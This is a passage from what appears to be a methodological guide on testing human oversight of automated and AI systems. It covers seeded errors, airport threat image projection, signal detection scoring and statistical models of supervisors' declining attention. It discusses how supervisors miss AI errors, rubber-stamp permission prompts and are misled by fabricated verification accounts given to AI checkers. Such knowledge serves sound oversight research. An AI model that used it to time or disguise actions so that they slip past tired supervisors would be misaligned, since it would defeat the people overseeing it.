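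To get 720 exposures at the real rate, the developer would need 720 clerks for one morning each, or 60 clerks for 12 mornings. Evans and colleagues spread their cases over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. But only one radiologist read each planted case, so they had to treat the whole group as a single observer and could not compare individuals. A design like theirs would also need many more cases to measure a decline within a shift.

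Using different kinds of errors may reduce the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. The researchers scattered 50 extra displays, each containing a target, among the 150 ordinary ones. When all the extra targets were Ts, for example, the students got better at finding Ts in the ordinary displays but not Os.

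Eye tracking suggested a reason for this, because in a version where 80 percent of the extra targets were of one kind, people looked first at letters that resembled that kind. Similarly, if most of the seeded errors involve missing goods, clerks may learn to open the delivery record and stop looking at bank details. Using twelve kinds of error, once each, would give them less of a pattern to learn. But nobody appears to have tested this with payments or agents, and searching for letters is a much simpler task.

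The extra targets also improved detection when the researchers gave no feedback on them, so a tester cannot avoid the problem by withholding feedback. To find out how serious it is, the developer could give some clerks 12 errors and others three, include the same three errors in both groups, and compare how often each group catches those three. If the rates are equal and the estimate is reasonably precise, the extra nine errors probably had little effect. If the group with 12 catches more of the shared errors, its catch rate overstates how well clerks would do in ordinary work.

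Feedback also affects how often people report errors. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards saying "nothing here" was larger when people learned after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback only on planted errors tends to have the opposite effect, because it reminds people that errors exist. If a test is meant to resemble ordinary supervision, it is best to give supervisors the same feedback they get at work, which for most clerks is none.

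### Threat image projection

Airports have planted errors in real work for years. Their system, threat image projection, merges a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener inspects the result like any other bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the machine immediately reveals that it was artificial. The machine also records the response, and the screener's performance score is the share of artificial weapons they report. Under EU rules, a screener who scores below the minimum must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work. Authorities also control the images. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the image library approved for the country's aviation screening equipment.

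The system has three purposes: to make threats less rare, to give screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide, and to measure performance. These purposes interfere with each other. Messages about artificial weapons may keep screeners more alert, as Mackworth's loudspeaker did in the clock test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports that had adopted the system and screeners found the work more engaging. The score therefore measures how well screeners perform with the system on. That is acceptable for an airport that uses it permanently, but a company that plants errors for one week cannot assume that its clerks will do as well the following month.

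Projected images can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport. After correcting for the extra misses they had deliberately included, they found that screeners considered 34 percent of the images unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle. In other images it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Most of the unrealistic images showed trays of loose items. Screeners judged 65 percent of the tray images unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of the images of bags and suitcases.

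Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of the projected weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this score probably overestimates the share of real weapons screeners would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They consider it more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected images also tend to do well on a certification test. The ratings are also limited, because screeners have rarely seen a real bomb in an X-ray and may not know what a realistic one looks like.

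A tester can look for similar flaws in seeded payments by showing clerks a mixture of seeded and natural errors and asking them to pick out the seeded ones. If they can, they may have learned to recognize the tester's errors, and their catch rate is weak evidence of how well they catch natural ones.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that airports had not sent complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This made the results less useful for improving training. Because the detailed US performance data are secret, outside researchers cannot easily check how often the images should appear or which ones work best.

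Planting errors may not be the best method for an organization that mainly wants to catch more real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. The advantage of planted errors is that they measure how well people detect errors, which a second reader alone does not do.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

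Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors remain. Software engineers call this error seeding, and the IBM computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed it in the early 1970s. A test manager adds known faults to a program without telling the testers where, and the testers search for faults of any kind. If they find three-quarters of the seeded faults, the manager assumes they have also found three-quarters of the natural ones.

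Let S be the number of seeded errors and s the number of those that people find. Let N be the unknown total of natural errors and n the number of those that people find. If both kinds are equally easy to find, then s/S should be about equal to n/N, which gives

N = nS/s.

Suppose an accounts department plants 20 wrong payments over several months, and its clerks catch 15 of them along with 30 natural errors. The estimated total of natural errors is 30 × 20/15 = 40, so about 10 went through unnoticed.

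The method is related to capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population.

Reviewers can use the same idea without planting anything. Suppose two accountants independently check the same payments. One finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The second accountant found 16 of the first one's 24 errors, or two-thirds, so the 20 errors on the second list are probably about two-thirds of the total. That puts the total at about 30. Together the accountants found 28, so about two errors remain unfound. But if both accountants notice the same obvious errors and overlook the same subtle ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low.

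Seeding has a similar weakness. Suppose the department's clerks catch 75 percent of the seeded payments but only 50 percent of the natural errors, because the seeded ones are easier. From the 30 natural errors they found, the formula estimates a total of 40, with 10 missed. The true total is 60, so 30 wrong payments have gone through. The formula's estimate equals the true total multiplied by the natural catch rate and divided by the seeded one, so seeds that are easier to catch than natural errors always make it underestimate how many errors were missed.

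An independent estimate of how often people catch natural errors can help check whether seeded errors are too easy. Wolfe's 2016 review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, notes that radiologists at work missed 30 percent of planted cancers, which is at the upper end of the 20 to 30 percent miss rate that other research suggests for real ones. The planted cancers were therefore probably not much easier to spot than real ones. A company could have auditors recheck a random sample of approved payments in depth, then compare the share of natural errors that clerks had caught with their catch rate for seeded ones.

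Chance also affects the estimate. With 15 catches out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the seeded catch rate runs from about 51 to 91 percent. Even if seeded and natural errors are equally hard to catch, finding 30 errors is therefore consistent with a total of 33 to 59.

If clerks catch fewer errors as a session goes on, pooling the whole session can skew the estimate of natural errors. Suppose clerks catch nine of ten seeded errors early in their shifts but only six of ten late, and they find 30 natural errors, 27 of them early. Estimating each period separately gives 30 natural errors early and five late, or 35 in all. The pooled formula gives 40, because it applies the average catch rate to errors that clerks mostly encountered while they were fresh. If most of the natural errors had come late, the pooled estimate would have been too low.

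## Scoring catches, misses and false alarms

Suppose the clerks in the invoice test catch 80 percent of the wrong payments in the first hour and 60 percent in the last. To find out whether they have become worse at recognizing wrong payments or only more reluctant to object, the tester also has to count how often they objected to correct payments.

In the first hour, the 60 clerks together review 4,800 payments, of which 240 are wrong. Their decisions might divide like this:

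| | Wrong payment | Correct payment |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk returns it | 192 catches | 456 false alarms |
| Clerk approves it | 48 misses | 4,104 correct approvals |
| Total | 240 | 4,560 |

The catch rate (H, for hit rate) is 192 ÷ 240 = 0.80. The false alarm rate (F) is 456 ÷ 4,560 = 0.10. A clerk who returned every payment would have an H of 1, but also an F of 1.

Overall accuracy is also a poor score. These clerks make the right decision on 89.5 percent of payments, but a clerk who approved every payment without reading it would be right on 95 percent.

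### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory combines H and F to separate the two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Applied to the clerks, the theory assumes that each payment arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong payments arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, since a correct payment to a new supplier can look odd and a wrong one can look routine. The clerk returns any payment that arouses suspicion above a threshold called the response criterion.

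In the simplest version of the theory, the clerk's suspicion follows one bell curve for correct payments and another of the same width for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the clerk cannot tell wrong payments from correct ones.

Nobody can observe a clerk's suspicion directly, but the tester can work backwards from H and F using a function called z. It converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, namely the point with that proportion of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. To have 80 percent on the left, the point must be 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.80) is 0.84. Similarly, z(0.10) is −1.28. Excel's NORMSINV function does the conversion. The formulas are then

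d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where c gives the position of the criterion relative to the point midway between the two peaks. A positive c means that the clerk leans towards approving, and a negative c means that the clerk leans towards objecting.

Here are the first hour and two possible versions of the last:

| | First hour | Last hour, case A | Last hour, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, H | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
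| False alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −1.88 | −1.28 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.13 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Share of all payments approved | 86.5% | 94.1% | 87.5% |

The catch rate falls by the same amount in both cases. In case A, clerks can still tell wrong payments from correct ones as well as they could at nine o'clock, but they object less readily. In case B, their ability to tell them apart has declined. A clerk shown one wrong payment and one correct one side by side would pick out the wrong one about 93 percent of the time with a d′ of 2.12, but only about 86 percent of the time with a d′ of 1.53.

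The criterion also rises in case B, even though the clerks return correct payments exactly as often as before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two peaks, and that midpoint moves when the wrong payments become less suspicious to the clerks. Since the rise could be mistaken for growing reluctance, a tester should report H and F alongside d′ and c.

The two cases call for different remedies. In case A, the developer might make it quicker to return a payment or remind clerks what a wrong one costs. In case B, the same changes would mostly produce more false alarms, and shorter sessions or clearer evidence would be more promising. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed. Sensitivity and the criterion can also change together. *Periodic performance feedback and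 cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute laboratory task in which people became less sensitive and more reluctant to respond, though performance feedback reduced both changes.

A stricter criterion can be the right one, depending on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing and 19 payments in 20 are correct. The clerks' criterion in the first hour would then be ideal if a missed error cost about 12 times as much as a needless return, and the criterion in case A would be ideal if it cost only about three times as much. If a wrong payment typically loses the company thousands of dollars and a needless return takes five minutes of someone's time, the clerks in case A object too seldom.

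### Uses in the oversight of AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study how people oversee AI. They argue that oversight cannot reliably reduce risk unless supervisors reliably detect errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can each affect supervisors' sensitivity to errors, their readiness to report one, or both. In one such experiment, reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2024), people checked information that an AI had extracted. Their error detection changed significantly with what they learned before the task and with how the screen presented the information.

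The clearest example of why the distinction matters comes from AI models that check other AI models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, using customer reviews as evidence. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the recommending model had supposedly verified its choice. When the reviews were not labelled by restaurant, these accounts reduced the checkers' accuracy from 80 to 70 percent.

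The checkers still caught practically every error and d′ did not fall, so this does not indicate worse judgement. But they wrongly rejected 60 percent of the correct recommendations, up from 39 percent, and c moved from −0.94 to −1.59. More capable checkers would not have been the obvious remedy, and labelling each review with its restaurant removed much of the problem. Chen and colleagues did not test people, who might respond to such an account by relaxing.

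### When the formulas mislead

Supervisors who rarely object produce few false alarms, which makes d′ hard to calculate. If a clerk returns none of the 76 correct payments in an hour, F is 0 and z(F) is minus infinity. The usual correction adds 0.5 to both the number of catches and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of wrong payments and the number of correct ones. F then becomes 0.5 ÷ 77, or about 0.006. Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of this correction recommend applying it to everyone, including people without extreme rates. Some researchers use A′ instead, which avoids the infinite values. But simulations described in *The vigilance decrement* show that A′ falls when the criterion moves away from neutral, even if sensitivity stays the same.

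The correction produces a number but doesn't add the missing information. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) warns that when false alarms start near zero, a stricter criterion can't be distinguished from a loss of sensitivity, because the false alarm rate has no room to fall.

Suppose clerks begin by returning only 0.5 percent of correct payments. By the last hour they have become more reluctant to object, and their catch rate has fallen from 80 to 60 percent, but their sensitivity has not changed. Their false alarm rate would then be about 0.08 percent. An individual clerk would probably have no false alarms in either hour, so the formula would wrongly show a loss of sensitivity. But all 60 clerks together would be expected to have about 23 false alarms in the first hour and four in the last, which is enough to show that they had become more reluctant to object. Pooling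 works best if the clerks are similar.

Another solution is to include correct items that look wrong at first. For instance, the delivery record might list 30 chairs on Monday and the other ten on Thursday, so a clerk who reads only the first line would return the payment by mistake. *The vigilance decrement* describes a test of this idea by Thomson and others, who asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For some participants, the other words included a few animals without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to decline over the session when the researchers counted all the words, but not when they compared the four-legged animals only with the animals without four legs. Critics dispute how far this result applies to other vigilance tasks.

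Adding many such lures makes the work less realistic, and clerks who keep seeing suspicious payments may become more alert. A few are probably worth including, at the same rate every hour. The tester should report false alarms on lures separately from those on ordinary payments.

Signal detection theory also assumes that the supervisor has looked at every item. Suppose that in the last hour clerks approve a quarter of the payments without looking, and examine the rest as well as ever. Their catch rate falls from 80 to 60 percent and their false alarm rate from 10 to 7.5 percent. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.69 and a c of 0.59, which suggests that the clerks have become less able to recognize errors and more reluctant to report them, although neither is true of the payments they examined. To detect the skipped payments, the tester needs other evidence, such as a record of which documents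 each clerk opened.

The assumption that both bell curves have the same width can also fail. Wrong payments probably vary more than correct ones, because some errors are glaring and others subtle. If the curve for wrong payments were one and a half times as wide, clerks who started with the rates in the table and became stricter until F was 3 percent would catch 67 percent of errors. Their d′ would appear to rise from 2.12 to 2.32, although their ability had not changed.

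The tester cannot tell from approvals and returns alone whether the widths are equal. To find out, the tester would have to ask clerks to rate each payment, for example on a four-point scale from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong". Each cut-off on the scale gives a pair of values for H and F, and plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures sensitivity without assuming equal widths, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. But rating 240 payments would force clerks to think about each one in a way their job does not, so it is better to collect ratings in a separate session.

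### Late, vague and ineffective catches

The formulas need a yes or a no for every error, and real responses are often somewhere in between. The tester should write the scoring rules before seeing any results, and should score whether the clerk stopped the payment separately from whether the clerk identified the error. For the payment for 40 chairs, of which only 30 arrived, the rules might look like this:

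| What the clerk does | Stopped the payment? | Identified the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns it and writes that ten chairs are missing | Yes | Yes |
| Returns it and writes "something looks off" | Yes | No |
| Returns it because of a supposed mistake in the supplier's address | Yes | No |
| Approves it, then asks the finance office to cancel it | Only if the request comes before the money would have left | Yes, if the request mentions the missing chairs |
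| Writes a note about the missing chairs but approves it | No | Yes |

A company that wants to avoid losing $1,000 cares mainly about the first score. A tester who wants to know whether clerks examine the evidence needs the second, because clerks who return a tenth of all correct payments will also return some wrong ones by luck. Chen and colleagues called a rejection that names the actual fault a "right-reason hit", and found that 98 percent of their AI checkers' catches qualified. Without this check, it would be unclear whether the checkers' near-perfect catch rate came from rejecting so much.

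Vague suspicion may still be informative. If clerks write "something looks off" about 15 percent of wrong payments and 2 percent of correct ones, they are noticing something real. If the two rates are equal, these comments are false alarms that match errors only by chance. Two people should classify the comments independently, without knowing which hour each comes from. An accountant should recheck every apparent false alarm, in case the clerk has found a natural error that everyone else missed.

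Corrections can be partial too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave Greek teachers a student's exercise wrongly marked 5 out of 10. The list of right and wrong answers showed that the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the correct one. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by about 1.4 points on average if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.6 if they thought an algorithm had. A score that counted any change as a catch would have treated a teacher who raised the mark from 5 to 6 the same as one who raised it to 8.

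Some supervisors reach the right answer but change it after seeing an AI's advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The AI was right 90 percent of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. Half of the participants judged each recording before seeing the advice. The accuracy of their first judgements did not change significantly, but their final answers became less accurate as the AI got worse. Giving such supervisors reasons to trust their own judgement would probably help more than teaching them to recognize errors.

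### Errors that unfold over several steps

An agent's mistake can come long before any harm. During the database migration, the agent might label the backup folder as temporary at prompt 180, add it to a list of folders to remove at prompt 200 and delete it at prompt 214. The engineer has three chances to notice a single error. If the engineer overlooks it each time, counting three misses would exaggerate the failure. If the engineer stops the deletion in time, it would be odd to count two misses and a catch.

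The tester should treat the whole sequence as one item. The scoring window opens when the engineer could first see evidence of the error and closes at the last moment when an objection would prevent the harm. Any correct objection within this window is a catch. To measure false alarms, the tester needs similar sequences in which the agent really is removing a temporary folder.

Detection delay is the time from the first visible evidence to the objection. It can reveal a decline that the catch rate doesn't show. If engineers stop the deletion at prompt 181 early in the session and at prompt 213 late in it, their catch rate is 100 percent both times, but the later catch leaves them almost no margin for error. In early laboratory studies summarized in *The vigilance decrement*, people generally responded more slowly as they detected fewer signals. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that signal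 detection theory has no clear interpretation of response times. The tester therefore has to report the delay separately from d′.

Averaging the delay over only the errors that engineers caught can mislead. Suppose they catch eight of ten errors early in a session, some after much thought, but later catch only the three most obvious of ten, all immediately. The average delay would fall even though they missed more errors. It is safer to report the share of all errors that engineers caught within one prompt, within ten prompts and before the harm, which counts misses too.

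The error can also be a gradual deterioration of the whole system. In the last block of the heart-sound study, where the AI was always wrong, participants still gave the right answer 58 percent of the time, so they were overriding much of its advice. But only 12.5 percent of them reported afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 37.5 percent when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. A supervisor who corrects individual errors without noticing the trend will not switch the system off or call for help, so a tester should score correcting errors and noticing the trend separately. The study cannot show how time on task affected either one, because the AI always deteriorated in the same order.

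Schlicker and colleagues also suggest two standards for judging oversight as a whole, neither of which can be checked with a catch rate. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, so human involvement made the results worse. Later, people with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it.

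### Errors that people disagree about

H and F can't be calculated until someone decides which items are wrong. This is easy when ten chairs are missing, but harder when a supervisor has to judge whether an AI has treated job applicants fairly. One supervisor may object because the AI shortlisted a smaller share of women than of men, while another may approve the same list because the AI applied identical requirements to everyone. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone who uses signal detection theory to study unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

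The tester should tell supervisors which standard applies. Otherwise, some apparent misses will be differences of opinion. If the organization has no standard, several experts can judge each item independently before the test. The tester can use the items they agree on to calculate d′. For the rest, the tester can report how often supervisors objected, and whether this changed during the session, without calling either answer a mistake. The agreed items are probably easier to judge, though, so a catch rate based only on them will overstate how well supervisors catch errors.

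### Approval rates

Companies rarely know which of an agent's actions were wrong, but they usually know how many their users approved. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs certain commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, reports that users approved 97 percent of these prompts. Anthropic had already described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That may well happen, but a 97 percent approval rate is not evidence of it, because a perfect supervisor would have approved the same share if 97 percent of the commands were harmless.

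Suppose users approve 9,700 of 10,000 prompts and deny 300. If 300 prompts were dangerous, users may have denied all of them or none, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If 1,000 were dangerous, users caught at most 30 percent. The true error rate therefore gives an upper limit on the catch rate, and that limit is below 100 percent only when dangerous prompts outnumber denials. Calculating the catch rate also requires knowing how many of the denied prompts were dangerous.

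Changes in the approval rate are no easier to interpret. In case B, clerks miss twice as many wrong payments in the last hour as in the first, but the share of payments they approve rises by only one percentage point, from 86.5 to 87.5 percent. If only one payment in 240 were wrong, the same drop in the catch rate would raise approvals by less than a tenth of a point. Approvals rise much more in case A, even though clerks there recognize errors as well as they did at the start. Approvals would also rise if the agent made fewer mistakes.

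A company can measure the real catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did in a separate test where people caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Alternatively, it can have experts check every denied prompt and a random sample of the approved ones. When errors are rare, the sample has to be large. If one approved prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, experts who check 500 will probably find none.

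## Estimating how the catch rate changes during a session

To tell a falling catch rate from one that was low all along, the tester needs to know when in the session each caught or missed error appeared. The tester can seed one error per person, at a random point in the session, or several per person.

### One error per person or several

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) used the first design. Participants worked for 30 minutes on a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, but the automation failed only once. People who also had other flight tasks were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, as was a group that did a simple watching task. But people who only had to monitor the simulated engine noticed the failure equally often early and late.

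If each supervisor sees only one seeded error, no earlier one can put them on guard, and errors stay almost as rare as they are at work. The analysis is also simple, because each answer comes from a different person. But if a supervisor misses an error at minute 107, we can't tell whether they would have caught it at minute 7. Because the design compares different people, it can show that the group's catch rate fell, but not which supervisors changed or how suddenly they did.

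*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested each person on many errors. Baggage screeners at European airports must take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes, and the study examined whether that limit could be longer. For four months, 22 screeners at one airport could work for up to an hour at a time. Threat image projection showed each screener an average of 287 artificial threats over about 53 sessions, or roughly five per session. With that many answers, a tester can compare each person's late performance with their own early performance, and needs far fewer people. The drawback is that extra errors can keep people alert, as the prevalence experiments suggest, and the first one may reveal that they are being tested.

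Spreading the errors over several days is a compromise. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), for example, assessed how well operators detected a single automation failure over three sessions. The tester can also plant several errors in one session, with each person's first error placed at random anywhere in the session, and then analyse the first errors alone, as if each person had received only one. The invoice test would need a small change for this, because every clerk in it sees a wrong payment within the first ten minutes.

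### Minutes and items

"Late in the session" can mean after many minutes or after many items. An engineer who answers a permission prompt every 15 seconds sees 240 in the first hour, while one who gets a prompt every minute sees 60. Shorter shifts should help if minutes matter most, but if the number of prompts matters most, the developer should require approval for fewer harmless commands.

The invoice test cannot separate the effects of elapsed time and repetition, because a payment arrives every 45 seconds and every clerk reaches item 160 at minute 120. The developer could send payments to half of the clerks every 90 seconds. These clerks would reach item 80 at minute 120, while the others would reach it at minute 60. If the catch rate fell at the same minute in both groups, elapsed time would be the more likely cause, and if it fell at the same item, repetition would be. The comparison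 is imperfect because clerks with twice as long for each payment may also check it better from the start.

At airports, time and pace appear to act together. Buser and colleagues found that the hit rate held steady at low and average workloads and fell over the session only when screeners were analysing many images per minute. They also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94 percent of artificial threats at first, 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30. Screeners with a slower flow of bags showed no decline. However, screeners partly control their own pace. Someone who has begun to skim gets through more images, so a high pace may be a result of falling attention as well as a cause. A test would need to set the pace at random to separate the two explanations.

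### Three ways to model a decline

Logistic regression is the usual starting point. It estimates the probability *p* that a particular person catches a particular error at time *t*:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·t + u(person) + v(error)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a catch, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. The term *u* is higher for people who are good at catching errors, and *v* is higher for errors that are easy to catch. The main output is *b*, the change over time, with a confidence interval. If an average clerk catches 80 percent of average errors at minute 30 and 60 percent at minute 150, the odds fall from 4 to 1.5. With *t* in hours, *b* is about −0.49, so the odds fall by 39 percent every hour.

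This version assumes that the log odds change at a constant rate, and that the rate is the same for everyone. The first assumption is doubtful if most of the loss comes within about 35 minutes, as Teichner found for stationary signals. The tester can relax it by estimating a separate level for each half-hour. If each person has seen several errors, the tester can also relax the second assumption by estimating a separate slope for each person. With only one error per person, the model cannot distinguish *u* from chance.

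Buser and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with terms for minutes worked, images per minute, their product, the day of the study and the time of day, plus effects for each screener and session. Differences between screeners explained about 10 percent of the variation in detection, while minutes, pace and the other measured conditions together explained less than 2 percent. A tester who leaves individual differences out of the model therefore ignores the largest known source of variation.

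A change-point model describes a sudden drop instead of a slope. Each person has a catch rate p₁ before some time τ and a lower rate p₂ afterwards:

p = p₁ if t < τ

p = p₂ if t ≥ τ

The model estimates τ for each person, with a margin of uncertainty, and should allow for people who never change. It needs data on several errors per person. If someone who is looking catches 80 percent of errors and someone who has stopped catches 5 percent, each miss is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 times as likely from the person who has stopped, and three misses in a row are about 107 times as likely. This evidence is weaker when the tester searches every record for a run of misses, because some runs occur by chance. Among 60 clerks who each see 12 errors and catch 80 percent throughout, about four will miss three in a row at some point.

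Survey researchers face the same problem with people who stop reading the questions. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023) presents a method that searches each person's answers for the point, if any, at which careless responding began, and limits how often it wrongly flags attentive people. The method needs no planted questions because it checks every answer for inconsistency with the person's other answers and for repetitive patterns, such as a run of identical choices. A tester of oversight could apply the same idea to the time spent on each payment and the documents opened, which yield 240 observations per clerk, compared with 12 from the seeded errors.

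The simple change-point model also assumes that people who stop never start again. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019), which reviews models of school and university tests, calls this a strong assumption and cites evidence that test-takers guess carelessly throughout a test, not only towards the end. A model that lets people stop and start again avoids the assumption. In one such model, reported in *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees’ Strategy Differences during Testing*, nearly 95 percent of test-takers began by answering consistently and little changed during the first half of the test, but by the last item 20 percent were answering erratically. Supervisors probably start again more readily than test-takers, because an odd-looking payment or an email from a supplier can bring their attention back.

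A survival model estimates how long people continue to examine items. Medical researchers use such models to study how long patients live after treatment, and here the "event" is the moment when a supervisor stops looking. Its main output is S(t), the share of people still looking at time *t*. A common version, the Cox model, also estimates how conditions affect the rate of stopping:

rate of stopping at time t = r₀(t) · exp(b·x + w)

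Here r₀(t) is the baseline rate, which can rise and fall freely over the session. The variable *x* might be 1 for clerks who expect to discuss their decisions with a manager and 0 for the others. The variable *w* is a person's own tendency to stop, which the tester can estimate reliably only by observing the same person in several sessions. The model assumes that *x* multiplies the rate by the same factor throughout the session. In *Imagining a Supportive Close Person and Sustained Engagement in a Cognitive Task*, people worked on mazes until they quit or reached the 25-minute limit. Those who imagined a supportive person quit at 15 percent of the control group's rate.

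People who reached the session limit were still looking for errors, and nobody knows how much longer they would have continued. Statisticians call these observations censored, and a survival model includes each person up to the point where observation ended. Suppose that six of 60 clerks stop looking in the first hour, 14 others go home at the end of that hour, and ten of the remaining 40 stop looking in the second hour. The estimated share still looking after two hours is 0.90 × 0.75, or 67.5 percent. Counting the 14 who left as if they had kept looking would give 73 percent. The survival estimate is reliable only if the people who left would otherwise have behaved like those who stayed.

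A supervisor can stop looking and go on clicking "approve", so the tester can't directly observe when they stop. The tester therefore needs a rule for what counts as stopping, such as ten payments in a row approved without opening a document, and the estimated times will depend on that rule. Seeded errors alone give only a rough estimate of when a supervisor stopped. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* points out that tasks that need responses only to rare targets measure attention only intermittently. If a supervisor catches an error at minute 60 and misses the next ones at minutes 75 and 90, the best guess is that they stopped looking between minutes 60 and 75, but they may have still been looking and missed both errors.

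### A smooth average of sudden drops

A group's curve can have a completely different shape from the curves of the people in it. Imagine a large group of supervisors who each catch 80 percent of errors until they stop looking and 5 percent afterwards, because they still object to an occasional item. Their stopping times are spread evenly from minute 10 to minute 110. The group's catch rate is then

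0.80 × S(t) + 0.05 × [1 − S(t)]

which gives these results:

| Minute | Still looking | Group's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 35 | 75% | 61.25% |
| 60 | 50% | 42.5% |
| 85 | 25% | 23.75% |
| 110 | 0% | 5% |

The group's catch rate falls by 7.5 percentage points every ten minutes, although each supervisor's rate drops by 75 points in a single step. At minute 60 the group's rate is 42.5 percent, which no individual supervisor has at any time. A developer who mistook the curve for gradual fatigue might schedule a break at minute 60, when half of the supervisors would already have stopped looking, some of them 50 minutes earlier.

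If each supervisor's catch rate declined gradually from 80 to 5 percent, a test with one error per person would produce the same group curve as if supervisors had stopped looking abruptly at different times. Showing each supervisor two unrelated errors close together, around minute 60, can distinguish these possibilities. If everyone has declined gradually to 42.5 percent, about 18 percent of supervisors will catch both errors (0.425 × 0.425). If half are still at 80 percent and half have dropped to 5 percent, about 32 percent will catch both. The result would also be 32 percent if half had always been careful and half had never looked, so each supervisor needs to see errors near the start as well.

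Psychologists who study learning have known about this problem for decades. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's warning that an endless variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve. People may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, which makes the average curve look as if everyone learned it gradually. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements. A model that joined several separate curves fitted them significantly better than a single smooth curve, even after a correction for its extra complexity.

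Vigilance studies differ on whether individuals decline in the same way as the group average. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, the group's performance declined as expected, but between a third and two-thirds of the participants, depending on the measure, improved from the first block to the third. Some of that improvement was probably chance, since scores from single blocks are noisy. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, 24 of 25 people showed the same gradual decline as the average. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that individual declines are sudden, and should plot each person's results before choosing a model.

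A plot that lines people up by the moment when each seems to have stopped checking can exaggerate how suddenly the catch rate dropped. If the tester defines that moment as the start of a run of misses, the catch rate has to fall there, even in random data. It is safer to locate the moment from one kind of evidence, such as the log of opened documents, and measure the catch rate from another, the seeded errors.

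### How many errors the comparison needs

The number of errors depends mainly on the size of the decline. To compare an early catch rate p₁ with a late one p₂, the tester can use this standard formula, which gives a test at the 5 percent significance level an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference:

n = {1.96 √[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.84 √[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]}² / (p₁ − p₂)²

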